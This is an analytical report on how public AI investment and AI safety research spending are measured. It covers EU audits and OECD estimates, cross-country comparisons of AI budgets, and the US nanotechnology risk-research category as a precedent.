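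Announcements mix different kinds of money in the same way. In January 2024 the Commission presented a package for AI start-ups worth about €4 billion. The European Commission (2024) breaks this down in its reply to the auditors. The EU and member states provide €2.1 billion for supercomputers and related services, and €100 million of start-up finance is expected to attract another €1 billion. A further €500 million is for new uses of generative AI, and about €100 million is for two joint projects on language technology and digital models of cities. None of these items is for safety research, and about a quarter of the total is money that others might invest.

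### Estimating investment from national accounts

The Commission meant to review the plan every year, but the auditors found that it had written only one internal report, in 2022, without checking the amounts invested. To measure progress towards the €20 billion target, it relied on its Joint Research Centre (JRC), which estimated AI investment from national accounts, the statistics that governments use to calculate GDP. The JRC's estimate for 2020 was €12.7 billion to €16 billion. The auditors concluded that investment in 2018–2020 had exceeded the target, although the gap with the United States had more than doubled. The JRC had a mandate to supply data only for 2019 to 2021, so the Commission had no comparable figures for 2022 or 2023.

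The Commission's AI Office then worked with the OECD on *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence* (Fonteneau, Mollins and colleagues, 2025), a working paper that estimates AI investment in the EU at €257 billion for 2023. The paper divides this investment into four categories, shown below in billions of euros. The public column is calculated from the paper's published percentages.

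| Category | Total | Public sector | Largest item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | 105.3 | 49.9 | Pay of computing specialists who work on AI |
| Data and equipment | 95.4 | 11.9 | Software and databases |
| Research and development | 33.4 | 5.4 | – |
| Other intellectual property | 22.9 | 1.9 | Organisational capital, or a firm's knowledge of how it works |
| **Total** | **257.0** | **69.0** | |

Fonteneau and colleagues multiply the whole economy's spending on an item, such as software, by an AI intensity coefficient, an estimate of the share that relates to AI. For software and computers, the coefficient is the number of AI patents divided by the number of patents in information technology. For specialists' pay, it is an estimate of the share of a country's computing specialists who work on AI. For R&D, it is the average of two coefficients, one based on patents and one on scientific publications.

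For Germany, the method averages AI's share of patents in 2021 (2.5 percent) and its share of scientific publications in 2023 (15.1 percent) to get 8.8 percent. The published result implies that Germany's total public and private R&D investment was about €122.8 billion, and 8.8 percent of that is €10.8 billion. The patent share alone would have given €3.1 billion, and the publication share alone €18.5 billion.

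The coefficients produce some odd results in smaller countries. Lithuania's ratio of AI patents to information technology patents is 1.333, which is possible because the two definitions only partly overlap. Multiplying the country's total software investment of about €1.3 billion by this ratio gives €1.74 billion of AI software, which is more than the total. Slovenia had no AI patents and, in the data, no AI specialists, so nearly all of its estimated €69 million of AI investment is R&D inferred from publications. Romania also had no AI patents. When Fonteneau and colleagues tried a second set of coefficients that relied less on patents, Romania's total rose from €3.8 billion to €6.7 billion, while the EU total fell by 6 percent.

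The estimate for the EU ranges from €220 billion to €294 billion, but this range understates the uncertainty, at least for research. The upper end is calculated by multiplying each coefficient by one plus its standard deviation across countries. If the R&D shares had a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, Germany's 8.8 percent would be multiplied by 1.02, giving 9.0 percent, whereas adding the 2 points would give 10.8 percent. The range for R&D is therefore very narrow, even though the choice between patents and publications changes Germany's figure sixfold.

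The OECD's new estimate is 16 to 20 times the JRC's for 2020, and most of the difference can't be due to growth. By the OECD method, AI R&D alone came to roughly €30 billion in 2019, about twice what the JRC found for all AI investment a year later. The OECD estimate would also mean that the EU was investing nearly 13 times its yearly target of €20 billion. The Commission never defined what counts towards that target, so neither estimate can be used to tell whether the EU has met it.

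In *Measuring AI investment*, the OECD plans to add figures for 2024 and 2025 once the data are complete. National accounts will be a firmer source, but they will take longer. The UN's new rules for these accounts, adopted in March 2025, treat AI systems as an asset within computer software, and Fonteneau and colleagues expect the first national estimates by 2029 or 2030.

### Why this method can't measure safety research

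The coefficients measure how much of a country's inventing, publishing and teaching concerns AI, regardless of the work's purpose. If every German AI researcher switched to AI safety, their papers would still count as AI papers, so the publication share would stay at 15.1 percent. The patent share might fall, since methods for checking a model are probably patented less often than products, and Germany's AI investment would then appear to shrink.

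An analyst could try to build a coefficient for safety. Suppose 2 percent of German AI publications and no German patents were about safety in the narrow sense. Safety would then account for 0.30 percent of all German publications, and averaging this with zero for patents gives 0.15 percent, or €185 million. Leaving out patents doubles the estimate to €371 million. There is no good reason to prefer either figure, because both assume that money is spread evenly over publications. A theoretical paper on alignment may cost one researcher's salary for a few months, while a paper on a new model may require very expensive computing.

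Even a good coefficient would mainly measure company spending, because about 84 percent of the €33.4 billion is private R&D. The public part depends on who does the work. Fonteneau and colleagues define the public sector as public administration, education, health and social work, so a government grant to a software company would appear as private investment. The €5.4 billion of public AI research therefore doesn't measure what governments fund and isn't comparable with the US federal total.

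### Two official counts of the EU's own spending

The EU's own €1 billion a year should be easier to check, since the Commission signs the grants itself. The auditors tried this for 2014 to 2022 but found that the Commission had no accurate overview of its AI projects and had not labelled them systematically under the 2014 to 2020 programmes. The auditors therefore searched project titles for terms such as "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "deep learning", and added up the grants.

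The auditors found €1.4 billion of AI spending for 2018–2020, just short of the €1.5 billion target. They found the same amount for 2021 and 2022 combined, against a target of €2 billion. They attribute the second shortfall mainly to the late start of Horizon Europe, which left very few AI grants to sign in 2021.

The Commission counted more than €3 billion for the same two years. By its count, the EU beat the target by at least half, but by the auditors' count it fell 30 percent short. Part of the gap arises because the Commission counts money offered in calls for proposals, while the auditors count signed grants. The rest probably comes from the definition of an AI project. The Commission now labels AI projects in all parts of Horizon Europe, including those that merely use AI. A project on spotting forest fires in satellite images might get the label because it relies on machine learning,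 but a search of titles would miss it.

A title search could also miss safety research, such as a project called "Certified robustness of neural networks", which contains none of the three terms. The auditors were measuring total AI spending, so a few missing projects matter little to their result, but an analyst looking for safety research would miss some of the most relevant projects.

### The auditors' recommendations and the Commission's reply

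The European Court of Auditors concluded that the targets were "too vague and outdated" and that the Commission had no proper system for monitoring AI investment. It recommended that the Commission label AI spending across the whole EU budget by the end of 2025, using the same criteria everywhere, and set measurable targets for what the money achieves.

The Commission rejected both recommendations. An agreement between the EU institutions requires it to track spending on climate, biodiversity and gender equality, and it argued that it can't track other priorities unless the laws behind each programme oblige recipients to supply the data. It also said more tracking would burden recipients and member states. On performance, it pointed to its existing indicators. Three of the 14 for Digital Europe concern AI, covering co-investment in testing facilities, the use of those facilities and the resulting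 adoption of AI.

The argument about burden is strongest for the regional funds, which national and local bodies manage, and weaker for research. The Commission says in the same reply that EU support for AI research comes mainly from Horizon Europe and Digital Europe, and it already labels Horizon Europe projects. If it labelled Digital Europe projects by the same criteria, the labels would cover most of the relevant money without adding work for the bodies that manage the regional funds.

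Member states took a position between the two. According to the Council of the EU, they agreed in November 2024 that AI research needs measurable targets and indicators, provided that these don't add to the burden on recipients. Agence Europe's *EU Council wants more investment in AI* reports that they also said the 2018 targets "can no longer serve as a benchmark". The Commission had said the same in its reply and promised to reassess the targets by mid-2025. Yet the Commission's notice about the OECD's later study still gives €20 billion as the aim.

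The auditors also wanted each member state to agree a national target, but the Commission refused, saying this could lead countries to duplicate each other's work. Without national targets, it is unclear what each country contributes to the €20 billion. Of the 20 national authorities that answered the auditors' survey, only nine had multi-year targets for public AI spending. The OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*, published in November 2025, uses a survey and interviews from 2024 to map what member states are doing about data, infrastructure, research, support for firms and skills, but a map of policies doesn't provide a spending total. Adding up the national AI budgets would leave out spending by any countries that pay for AI from general research or digital policy budgets.

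### What the programme labels show

The Horizon Europe label records whether a project involves AI. It has no published subdivision for safety, so the €3 billion could include a great deal of safety research or almost none. The auditors' breakdown by subject suggests that much of the money goes to applications. Of the seven priority sectors in the 2021 plan, only health, robotics and smart mobility each received at least 10 percent of the AI grants under Horizon Europe.

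AI is one of Digital Europe's formal objectives. By the time of the audit, the Commission had opened calls worth €576 million under this objective, divided as follows.

| Item | € million | Relation to AI safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Data spaces, for sharing data within a sector | 437 | None, apart from any work on privacy |
| Testing and experimentation facilities | 110 | Broad sense at most |
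| Online platform of AI tools | 29 | None |

The testing facilities look the most like safety spending, but an analyst should leave them out of a narrow figure and list them separately in a broad one. Companies use the four facilities, which cover food and farming, health care, manufacturing and smart cities, to try out AI products before sale. Some of these trials will find dangerous faults, but the facilities exist to help firms adopt AI. A company that checks whether its harvesting robot works is testing a product, which the OECD's rules exclude from research. The 2018 plan envisaged €1.5 billion of EU money for such facilities, nearly fourteen times the amount in the calls, so quoting the plan would greatly overstate this spending.

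There is no agreed classification of AI to which the Commission could attach a safety label. The auditors found that the EU had paid for three separate classifications, one of them by the JRC, and that nobody had coordinated them.

### Adding up calls on trustworthy AI

The Commission uses "trustworthy AI" where US agencies would often write "safe" or "secure". Cluster 4 of Horizon Europe funds research to make AI more accurate, robust, reliable, safe and transparent. The Commission doesn't give an amount for this research, but an analyst can calculate one from CORDIS, the public database of EU research projects. Its records list the call that funded each project and the EU's contribution.

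Suppose a call on trustworthy AI funded five four-year projects at €8 million each, for a total of €40 million. The analyst reads the project summaries and finds that two are about detecting when a model will fail, two are about explaining loan decisions to customers, and one uses a reliable model to plan train timetables. Safety research then accounts for €16 million in the narrow sense and €32 million in the broad sense, or €4 million and €8 million a year.

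The amount to add up is the EU contribution, not the total cost of the project. Under Horizon 2020 the EU paid 74 percent of the cost of AI projects on average. At that rate, the two narrow-sense projects would cost €21.6 million in total, of which €5.6 million would come from other sources. Grants can also go to partners outside the EU, which received about €0.2 billion of the €1.4 billion that the auditors counted for 2018–2020.

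A sum of this kind is a minimum, because some EU grants go to researchers who propose their own subject. Such a grant to a mathematician for alignment theory would not appear under any call on AI, and finding it would mean searching project descriptions, as the next section explains. The auditors warn that CORDIS doesn't let users identify AI results consistently, so the analyst can't rely on a filter for AI to produce the list. Starting from the calls drawn up with the EU's partnership for AI, data and robotics would be worse, because by the end of 2022 they accounted for only 15 percent of AI grants under Horizon Europe.

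### The budget from 2028

The Commission's main legal objection to labelling AI spending was that the programme laws in force until 2027 don't require recipients to provide the data. This objection is much weaker for the next budget (2028–2034), because the EU has to write new programme laws anyway. The Commission's July 2025 proposals include a regulation with common rules for tracking spending across programmes.

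An analyst should check whether, in the final text, the list of activities that officials must use to classify spending has an entry for AI and a separate entry for AI safety research. An AI entry would let the Commission produce a single AI total, and disputes like the one over 2021 and 2022 would be less likely. Without a safety entry, the EU could have an accurate AI total after 2028 and still be unable to say how much of it goes to safety, as the United States is now.

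## Comparing AI research budgets across countries

The OECD and Eurostat apply one set of rules to GBARD, but GBARD has no total for AI. Anyone comparing AI budgets across countries therefore has to use totals that governments compile for their own strategies and budgets, and these totals cover very different things.

| Government | Latest AI figure | Period | Stage | Defence | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
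| United States | $2.8 billion | Fiscal 2026 | Request | Included, except classified work | Research |
| United Kingdom | £1.6 billion | Four years from April 2026 | Planned allocation | Defence ministry not included | Research and support for companies |
| Canada | More than C$2.3 billion | Mostly unstated | Announcement | None listed | Mainly adoption, start-up finance and computing |
| Japan | 502.7 billion yen | Fiscal 2026 | Initial budget | Included | Research, computing, adoption and training |
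| South Korea | About 16.5 trillion won | 2027 | Budget proposal | Not stated | Research, computing, adoption and public services |
| China | No official AI total | – | – | – | – |

The British figure comes from *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation*, published by UKRI, the country's largest public research funder. UKRI's AI budget rises from £244 million in 2026–27 to £524 million in 2029–30. Dividing the four-year total evenly gives £396 million a year, which overstates the first year by more than 60 percent. About £450 million of the total is for helping innovative companies, and some of that may not be research. UKRI counts £750 million for a national supercomputing service under another heading. It also counts grants for which researchers choose their own subject elsewhere, so a mathematician's grant for alignment theory would probably be missing from the AI figure.

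The British government has also promised £2 billion for its AI Opportunities Action Plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Adding this to UKRI's figure would probably count some money twice, because UKRI's figure includes work it will do for the science ministry.

A single project accounts for 77 percent of Japan's fiscal 2026 AI budget. The Cabinet Office's summary of that budget, *令和8年度ＡＩ関連予算について*, lists 387.3 billion yen for a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model) intended for robots. The total also includes 6.8 billion yen for research on unmanned combat vehicles. It leaves out programmes whose AI share officials could not separate.

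Japan's AI funding for fiscal 2026 is so far 21 percent below the 2025 total of 634.9 billion yen. The 2025 total includes an initial budget of 196.9 billion yen and a later addition of 438.0 billion yen, which the Cabinet Office's *経済対策におけるＡＩ施策について（令和７年度 補正予算）* lists separately. If only the initial budgets are compared, funding appears to have grown two and a half times. A supplementary budget for 2026 could still raise that year's funding above the 2025 total.

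Canada's figure is the least like a research budget. The largest items in its national strategy of June 2026 are C$700 million for subsidised computing, C$500 million to help businesses adopt AI and C$500 million for a start-up fund, according to a Globe and Mail report republished by the Canadian Franchise Association as *Ottawa's AI strategy includes more than $2.3-billion for training, adoption and startups* (2026). Together they make up about three quarters of the total. The newspaper calls the money new, but Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (2026) describes the strategy as a mixture of new and already announced measures.

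Earlier Canadian announcements overlap too. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the AI minister, lists C$925.6 million over five years for public AI computing, of which the government had already set aside C$800 million. It also lists C$705 million for a supercomputer and C$95 million for a secure computing facility under an older programme. Those two items total C$800 million, so they are probably the money already set aside.

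### Correcting a comparison of South Korea and the United States

South Korea's government approved its 2027 budget proposal on 1 September 2026. Financial News' *Government to invest 12 trillion won in public AI* (2026) reports 21.3 trillion won for AI and three "mega-projects" in semiconductors, AI data centres and physical AI (AI that controls machines). That is about $14.8 billion at 1,440 won to the dollar, roughly the rate that eNCA's *South Korea to triple AI spending, boost defence budget* uses for the 2026 budget. On these figures, South Korea appears to spend five times as much on AI as the United States, which spends $2.8 billion.

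| Correction | South Korea | United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 21.3tn won = $14.8bn | $2.8bn | 5.3 |
| AI only | 16.5tn won = $11.5bn | $2.8bn | 4.1 |
| Research only | 4.1tn won = $2.8bn | $2.8bn | 1.0 |
| Same year | 2.4tn won = $1.7bn | $2.8bn | 0.6 |
| Same stage of the budget | 2.4tn won = $1.7bn | $4.2bn | 0.4 |
| Purchasing power | 2.4tn won = $3.0bn | $4.2bn | 0.7 |

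The first correction removes spending that is not on AI. For example, the 21.3 trillion won seems to include 500 billion won of new capital for the state power company. Money Today's *'AI Budget Plan' Drafted by Government* (2026) reports that the science ministry will get about 9.4 trillion won for AI, 57 percent of the government's AI budget, which implies a total of about 16.5 trillion. That fits with the 67 percent rise reported in Yoo's *South Korea eyes sharp boost in AI, future-tech funding* (2026), given that the President had asked for 10.1 trillion won for 2026.

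The second correction, limiting the figure to research, has the largest effect. Money Today puts AI research at 4.1 trillion won. Much of the rest is for equipment and services, including 3.9 trillion won for AI chips.

The Korean figure is for 2027 and the American one is for fiscal 2026. The Korean proposal raises AI research funding 69.1 percent above the 2026 budget, so the 2026 amount was about 2.4 trillion won.

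The 2026 Korean figure is an adopted budget, while the American one is a request that Congress largely did not follow. The 2025 American estimate of $4.2 billion is a better comparison, though it is for one year earlier.

The last row assumes, as a rough figure, that 800 won buys in South Korea what a dollar buys in the United States. This conversion is reasonable for researchers' salaries, but not for AI chips, which cost much the same everywhere. The right ratio for a budget that pays for both is between 0.4 and 0.7.

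An analyst can't resolve two remaining differences from the published figures. The American total includes $0.9 billion for the Defense Department, and it isn't clear whether the Korean total includes military research. If it doesn't, the comparable American figure is $3.3 billion, and the ratio of Korean to American spending is 0.9 at purchasing power parity. The American total also includes the AI share of work in other fields, such as medical data. If the Korean category is closer to NITRD's AI area alone ($2.4 billion in 2025), the ratio is 1.3. An analyst can therefore reject the claim that South Korea spends five times as much as the United States on AI research, but can't be confident which country spends more.

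### Estimates for China

China publishes no total for AI spending, so comparisons rely on foreign estimates. The most careful attempt to produce one comparable with American figures is *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D* (Colvin, Liu and colleagues, 2020), a study for the US government. The study counted money only if it came from the central government, was for AI, was for R&D, and was likely to be paid out. Commentators had compared a $15 billion AI fund announced by the city of Tianjin with US federal spending, but the fund seemed to meet only the AI criterion, and the $15 billion wasn't a yearly figure.

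Colvin and colleagues found $138 million of Chinese civilian AI research spending in 2018 that was at least partly comparable with US spending. Of this, $32 million came from China's natural science foundation, $24 million from a set of national research programmes and $82 million from large state "megaprojects".

The result depends heavily on the definition of AI. An earlier analysis by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found $62 million to $267 million in the same national research programmes, although it examined less of their spending. The main reason for the difference was that Colvin and colleagues sorted projects into NITRD's exclusive areas and did not rely on projects' own descriptions to classify them as AI. Their $138 million is therefore best compared with NITRD's AI area, not the whole federal AI total.

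Colvin and colleagues also left out guidance funds, which are state-backed venture capital funds, and estimated these at no more than $6 billion in 2018. CSET's *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* agrees that money from such funds should not count as research spending, and adds that the published amounts are probably too high. Colvin and colleagues concluded that nobody could make a credible national estimate. The two funding bodies whose grants they could examine in full accounted for only about a tenth of China's civilian government research.

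VoxUkraine's *Control, Innovation, and Billions* cites a Bank of America projection of $56 billion of public AI investment in China for 2025. This can't be central government research money, because the central budget for all science and technology, including physics and medicine, was also about $56 billion that year. The budget estimate comes from Yicai's *China's Science Spending to Top USD58 Billion for First Time This Year* (2026), which reports a 2026 budget of 426.4 billion yuan ($61.7 billion), up 10 percent. The bank must have counted local governments, investment funds or spending other than research.

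Purchasing power matters more for China than for most countries. Caixin Global's *China Poised to Overtake US as Top Public Science Funder* (2026) puts Chinese government research spending in 2023 at $133 billion after adjusting for prices, compared with $155 billion for the United States. These figures cover all subjects, so estimating China's AI spending from them requires assuming what share of its research is on AI.

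### Counting projects directly with Fundstat

The OECD's Fundstat initiative classifies individual projects instead of relying on national categories. Its pilot study, *Measuring the AI content of government-funded R&D projects*, used project descriptions from 13 funding databases in eight countries and the EU. According to an OECD blog post, *A new approach to measuring government investment in AI-related R&D*, a project counts as AI if its abstract contains one core term, such as "machine learning", or at least two weaker terms. "Neural network" is a weaker term because it can also refer to brain cells.

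The OECD team started its list of terms from a medical vocabulary and an existing academic list. They used a language model to turn each word into a string of numbers that reflects how people use it, then searched AI journals for words with similar numbers. They deleted ambiguous words and repeated the search in the project databases. The method can also cover databases that aren't public, because the OECD can send its code to an agency and receive only the results.

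The team found $207 million of AI research funding in 2001 and nearly $3.6 billion in 2019. Some databases have no data for the early years, which accounts for part of this seventeenfold rise. Among funders with data throughout, the total roughly quadrupled, from $525 million in 2008 to $2.2 billion in 2018. These amounts are not adjusted for inflation (Science|Business, *EU, NIH, NSF are the world's largest public funders of artificial intelligence*, 2021).

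Fundstat's AI figures have large gaps. The American data cover only the NIH and the NSF, leaving out DARPA and the Department of Energy, and none of the 13 databases belongs to a defence ministry. South Korea and China are missing. The series ends in 2019, before the recent growth in AI budgets, so it is useful mainly as history. The definition of AI research is also broad, and includes medical projects that apply existing AI tools as well as those that invent new ones.

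The team sorted the AI projects into 21 topics under five themes, including general techniques, medical applications, and "AI prerequisites and impact". Safety is not one of the themes. A second list of terms could in principle pick out safety projects, but accepting any project that contains two weaker terms would work badly, because an abstract about lining up brain scans might contain both "neural network" and "alignment". Requiring one AI term and one safety term, and then having people read the results, would be more reliable.

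The OECD later used Fundstat for narrower subjects. *Measuring governments' R&D funding response to COVID‑19* identified pandemic research and sorted it by the World Health Organization's priorities. Aristodemou and colleagues then used Fundstat to classify research by societal goal. Pandemic research was easier to identify than AI safety research would be, because the disease had a new and distinctive name, while safety researchers use ordinary words such as "robustness" and "control".

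### Safety institutes with their own budget lines

Some governments publish an amount for AI safety because they have created a body for it. The clearest case is the UK's AI Security Institute, for which the British science ministry lists £66 million in 2025–26 and £60 million in each of the next four years (DSIT, 2025). According to a footnote, this funding is to maintain current operations. If prices rise by 2 percent a year, the £60 million in 2029–30 will buy what £56.5 million buys in 2026–27.

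The ministry puts the whole sum in its table of R&D plans, although routine tests of new models might not count as research.

Canada gave its AI Safety Institute C$50 million over five years, an average of C$10 million a year, and the June 2026 strategy adds another C$50 million. The ministry's briefing gives no period for the new money, so an analyst can't calculate a yearly amount. The institute shares the abbreviation CAISI with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so a search for "CAISI funding" will mix up the two bodies and their Canadian and US dollar figures.

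Only part of the Canadian money pays for safety research in the narrow sense. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025) describes an office for policy and international work, research grants managed by CIFAR, a partner body, and 13 projects with the National Research Council. The projects range from the risks of autonomous AI agents to deepfake detection, and one of the CIFAR projects deals with bias against dialects. The institute also has a C$1 million partnership with its British counterpart to fund alignment research. An analyst adding up the two countries' spending should count this sum only once.

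Japan also has an AI Safety Institute, but its funding is much harder to find. In its request for fiscal 2026, Japan's Cabinet Office listed about 0.7 billion yen for the institute and other bodies to help keep AI agents secure. The summary of the final budget doesn't list this item. It includes 1.1 billion yen for AI governance, but 0.9 billion of that goes to two other items, which leaves less than the amount requested. The government may have cut the item or moved it to another heading.

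Comparing a British institute's £60 million budget with an American centre's $11 million makes the UK look more than five times as generous. Percentages exaggerate the difference further because the totals cover different things. The British institute's budget equals about a quarter of UKRI's targeted AI funding for 2026–27, while the American centre's equals 0.4 percent of the federal AI total. The federal total includes medical computing and military research, but UKRI's figure excludes any AI research it funds under other headings. The British share will also fall to about 11 percent by 2029–30, even without a cut to the institute's budget, because UKRI's AI funding more than doubles.

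The comparison also misses safety research outside the institutes. Suppose country A gives its safety institute 40 million a year and funds another 10 million of safety research at universities. Country B has no institute, but its research council spends 35 million on safety and its defence ministry spends 25 million. B spends 60 million in total and A spends 50 million, but the published figures are 40 million for A and nothing for B. If B then moved its research council's safety grants into a new institute, its published figure would rise to 35 million with no new spending.

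An analyst comparing countries should therefore compare institutes only with institutes. The UK's £60 million is good evidence of a large public commitment to testing and studying advanced AI, since few governments publish a figure close to that, but it isn't enough to conclude that other governments spend less on safety research as a whole.

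## How earlier US technology budgets counted safety research

A safety institute's budget covers only one body. Measuring safety research spending across a whole government requires a category that every agency reports under, and the US government has had one for nanotechnology since 2005. The category is part of the budget crosscut of the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI), through which federal agencies coordinate research on materials and devices measured in billionths of a metre. Nanoparticles are small enough to enter cells, so Congress and outside groups wanted to know how much of the money went to studying the dangers.

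### The nanotechnology safety category

Agencies first sorted their nanotechnology research into nine "grand challenges", one of which was using the technology to improve the environment. The 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003 then required the National Science and Technology Council to set up program component areas, the kind of category that NITRD uses. Six of the seven areas the Council chose concerned the discovery, development and use of the technology. The seventh, "societal dimensions", covered the technology's risks together with education and ethics.

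According to GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2008), agencies agreed in fiscal 2005 to report research on nanotechnology's risks separately because concern about those risks was growing. The first figure was published in March 2005, according to the 2008 *Statement of Ambassador Richard M. Russell*, then a deputy director of the White House science office. In December 2007 the Council made environmental, health and safety research a separate area.

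Agencies were to count only research "whose primary purpose is to understand and address potential risks" to health and the environment. A study of whether inhaled nanoparticles damage the lungs would count, but an NIH project on using nanoparticles to deliver drugs would not, even though it also produces data on the particles' toxicity.

| Fiscal year | Safety category, $ million | Share of nanotechnology research |
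|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 37.7 | 3% |
| 2007 | 48.3 | 3% |
| 2008 | 67.9 | 4% |
| 2009 | 74.5 | 4% |
| 2010 | 90.2 | 5% |
| 2024 | 53.9 | 2.4% |
| 2025 estimate | 49.1 | 2.3% |
| 2026 request | 15.5 | 1.1% |

The figures up to 2010 come from GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2012), a second audit, and leave out money from the 2009 economic stimulus law. Inflation explains only a little of the growth in those years, since the total doubled even in constant prices. But $7.8 million of the 2010 figure came from the Food and Drug Administration and the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which had no figures in the crosscut before 2009. The figures from 2024 on come from the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026), where the category has a different name.

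### The 2008 audit

For its first audit, GAO checked the fiscal 2006 figure at the five agencies that accounted for 96 percent of it. Its staff independently read abstracts, grant applications and other documents for every project, then discussed the doubtful cases with the agencies. Of the 119 projects, 22 did not mainly study the risks of nanotechnology. Those 22 made up $6.5 million, or 18 percent, of the $37.0 million that the five agencies reported.

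The NSF funded 20 of the 22 projects. Several of these aimed to improve filters for water or gases, or to clean up polluted soil. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), which studies workplace hazards, funded the other two, which included sensors for detecting toxic gases. These projects used nanotechnology to make something else safer, just as the AI model that spots cracks in bridges uses AI to make bridges safer.

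GAO traced the errors mainly to the change of categories. Many of the 22 projects had begun under the old "grand challenge" for improving the environment. The Council then dropped that heading, and programme managers told GAO they chose the safety category because no other was closer. Agencies also had no guidance on whether to divide a project between areas, and only the NSF did so. No central office was likely to catch the mistakes, because OMB reviewed each agency's totals and not its list of projects.

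The official figure also left out relevant work. Between fiscal 2004 and 2007, the Food and Drug Administration paid for 15 projects on the health risks of nanomaterials out of its operating funds. None appeared in the total because the agency had no research budget. NIST told GAO that its work enabling safety studies, such as measuring the size and shape of particles, was much larger than the work it reported as safety research.

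GAO recommended better guidance. John Marburger, the President's science adviser, generally agreed with the findings but replied that the crosscut was "open to reasonable, different interpretations". He wrote that agencies already had more guidance on this subject than on perhaps any other area of federal research. He did not accept that more detail would improve coordination, and he promised only to discuss the matter with the agencies. His argument has some force if the figure is only a rough guide for officials who already know the projects, but much less if Congress uses it to judge whether the government is studying the risks enough, which was the issue in dispute.

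### An independent recount

The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, a research group at the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars, also did a recount of the 2006 projects. Maynard (2008) presented the result to the House science committee in *The National Nanotechnology Initiative Amendments Act of 2008*. Maynard, the group's chief science adviser, had earlier co-chaired the government's working group on nanotechnology risks.

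The group started with the 246 projects, worth $68 million, listed in the government's new strategy for risk research. It used published abstracts to grade each project as highly, substantially, somewhat or marginally relevant to the risks. It then graded its own inventory the same way, which included projects that the government had missed.

| Count for fiscal 2006 | Projects | $ million |
|---|---|---|
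| Government's list for its risk strategy | 246 | 68 |
| Official safety category, five agencies | 119 | 37.0 |
| The same, after GAO's audit | 97 | 30.5 |
| Recount of the government's list: highly relevant | 62 | 12.8 |
| Recount of the government's list: highly or substantially relevant | – | 28.9 |
| Recount of the group's own inventory: highly relevant | – | 20.4 |
| Recount of the group's own inventory: highly or substantially relevant | – | 37.8 |

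Maynard compared the $13 million with the $68 million and called the $68 million "highly misleading". This comparison makes the official accounts look worse than they were, because the $68 million covered more projects than the safety category. Most of the remaining gap depends on how relevant a project must be to count. If "substantially relevant" projects count, the recount of the government's list comes within $2 million of GAO's corrected figure, though the two counts may not include the same projects.

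Maynard's stronger complaint was that the government had listed the 246 projects without giving the funding or relevance of each, so nobody could check the total. The Project published its own project data, which let readers who preferred a looser or stricter definition use the grades to calculate their own total.

Officials mostly answered such criticism with their own totals. Physics Today's *Nanotech risk research needs strategy, money* (2006) reports that when Maynard estimated in 2006 that the government spent about $11 million a year on risk research, the director of the NNI's coordination office cited $35 million for 2005 and a projected $38 million for 2006. Eight days after Maynard's 2008 testimony, Russell told the Senate that funding under the narrow definition had more than doubled, from $35 million in fiscal 2005 to a requested $76 million for 2009.

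Floyd Kvamme, who co-chaired the President's council of science advisers, objected to a fixed minimum for such research. According to Physics Today's *Lawmakers fret over health, safety impacts of nanotechnology* (2008), he told the House committee that officials could not feasibly designate projects as exclusively about safety. But under the official definition, a project with several purposes could count if safety was the main one. GAO's staff had applied that test to 119 projects, with some disagreements to settle.

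### What changed after the audit

As of February 2012, the short definitions in OMB's budget circular were still the only written guidance. GAO repeated its audit for fiscal 2010 with seven agencies and found that 43 of 236 projects, again 18 percent, were not clearly directed at risks. The table shows the projects that failed GAO's test in each audit, with amounts in millions of dollars.

| Agency | 2006 projects | 2006 funding | 2010 projects | 2010 funding |
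|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | 20 of 66 | 6.4 of 21.1 | 20 of 49 | 10.0 of 27.1 |
| NIH | 0 of 18 | 0 of 5.6 | 3 of 58 | 1.3 of 27.7 |
| NIOSH | 2 of 23 | 0.1 of 4.3 | 2 of 49 | 0.1 of 9.8 |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 0 of 10 | 0 of 3.6 | 3 of 32 | 0.8 of 17.6 |
| NIST | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2.4 | 6 of 11 | 1.8 of 3.4 |
| Food and Drug Administration | – | – | 9 of 29 | 1.5 of 5.3 |
| Consumer Product Safety Commission | – | – | 0 of 8 | 0 of 0.5 |
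| **Total** | **22 of 119** | **6.5 of 37.0** | **43 of 236** | **15.5 of 91.4** |

The official figures were too high in both years but showed the trend correctly. At the five agencies in both audits, reported funding rose 131 percent between 2006 and 2010, while the funding that passed GAO's test rose 135 percent. A safety category with a steady error can therefore still show whether safety research is growing. It is less reliable for comparing agencies, because the errors varied widely between them.

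The 2012 audit also shows that agencies applied the same definition differently. NSF officials said they counted projects with some relevance to risks, a looser rule than the official one. NIOSH and the Food and Drug Administration counted all their nanotechnology research as safety research because it served their missions. NIST and the NSF divided a project's funding between safety and other research, but the NIH had a policy against doing so. If a research centre devoted 30 percent of a $10 million grant to studying risks, the NSF would report $3 million of safety research. The NIH would report nothing, unless the grant consisted of subprojects that it could classify one by one.

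The House committee's 2008 bill to renew the programme, which never became law, would have created a public database of the projects in the safety category. The committee's chairman had also threatened to require that 10 percent of nanotechnology funding go to safety research, but the committee left this out of the bill it approved.

### From safety to "responsible development"

The NNI's 2021 strategic plan rearranged the areas to match the initiative's goals, and the safety category became "Responsible Development". The name is broad enough to cover ethical and social questions as well as toxic particles. The National Science and Technology Council lists $53.9 million for the category in 2024 and $49.1 million in 2025, well below the 2010 level even before adjusting for inflation.

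Part of the fall in the responsible development category comes from a change in reporting. In 2010 the Food and Drug Administration counted all of its nanotechnology research in that category, but in 2024 it counted only $1.7 million of $12.4 million. If it had still counted everything, the category would have been $10.7 million larger in 2024.

For 2026 the President requested $15.5 million for nanotechnology risk research, 68 percent less than in 2025. Funding for nanotechnology research as a whole would fall by 32 percent. NIOSH would lose all of its $8.0 million, and the amounts for the NIH and the NSF would each fall by more than half. These are requests, and Congress may well have provided more. But because risk research has its own category, anyone can see that the administration wanted to cut it much more deeply than the rest.

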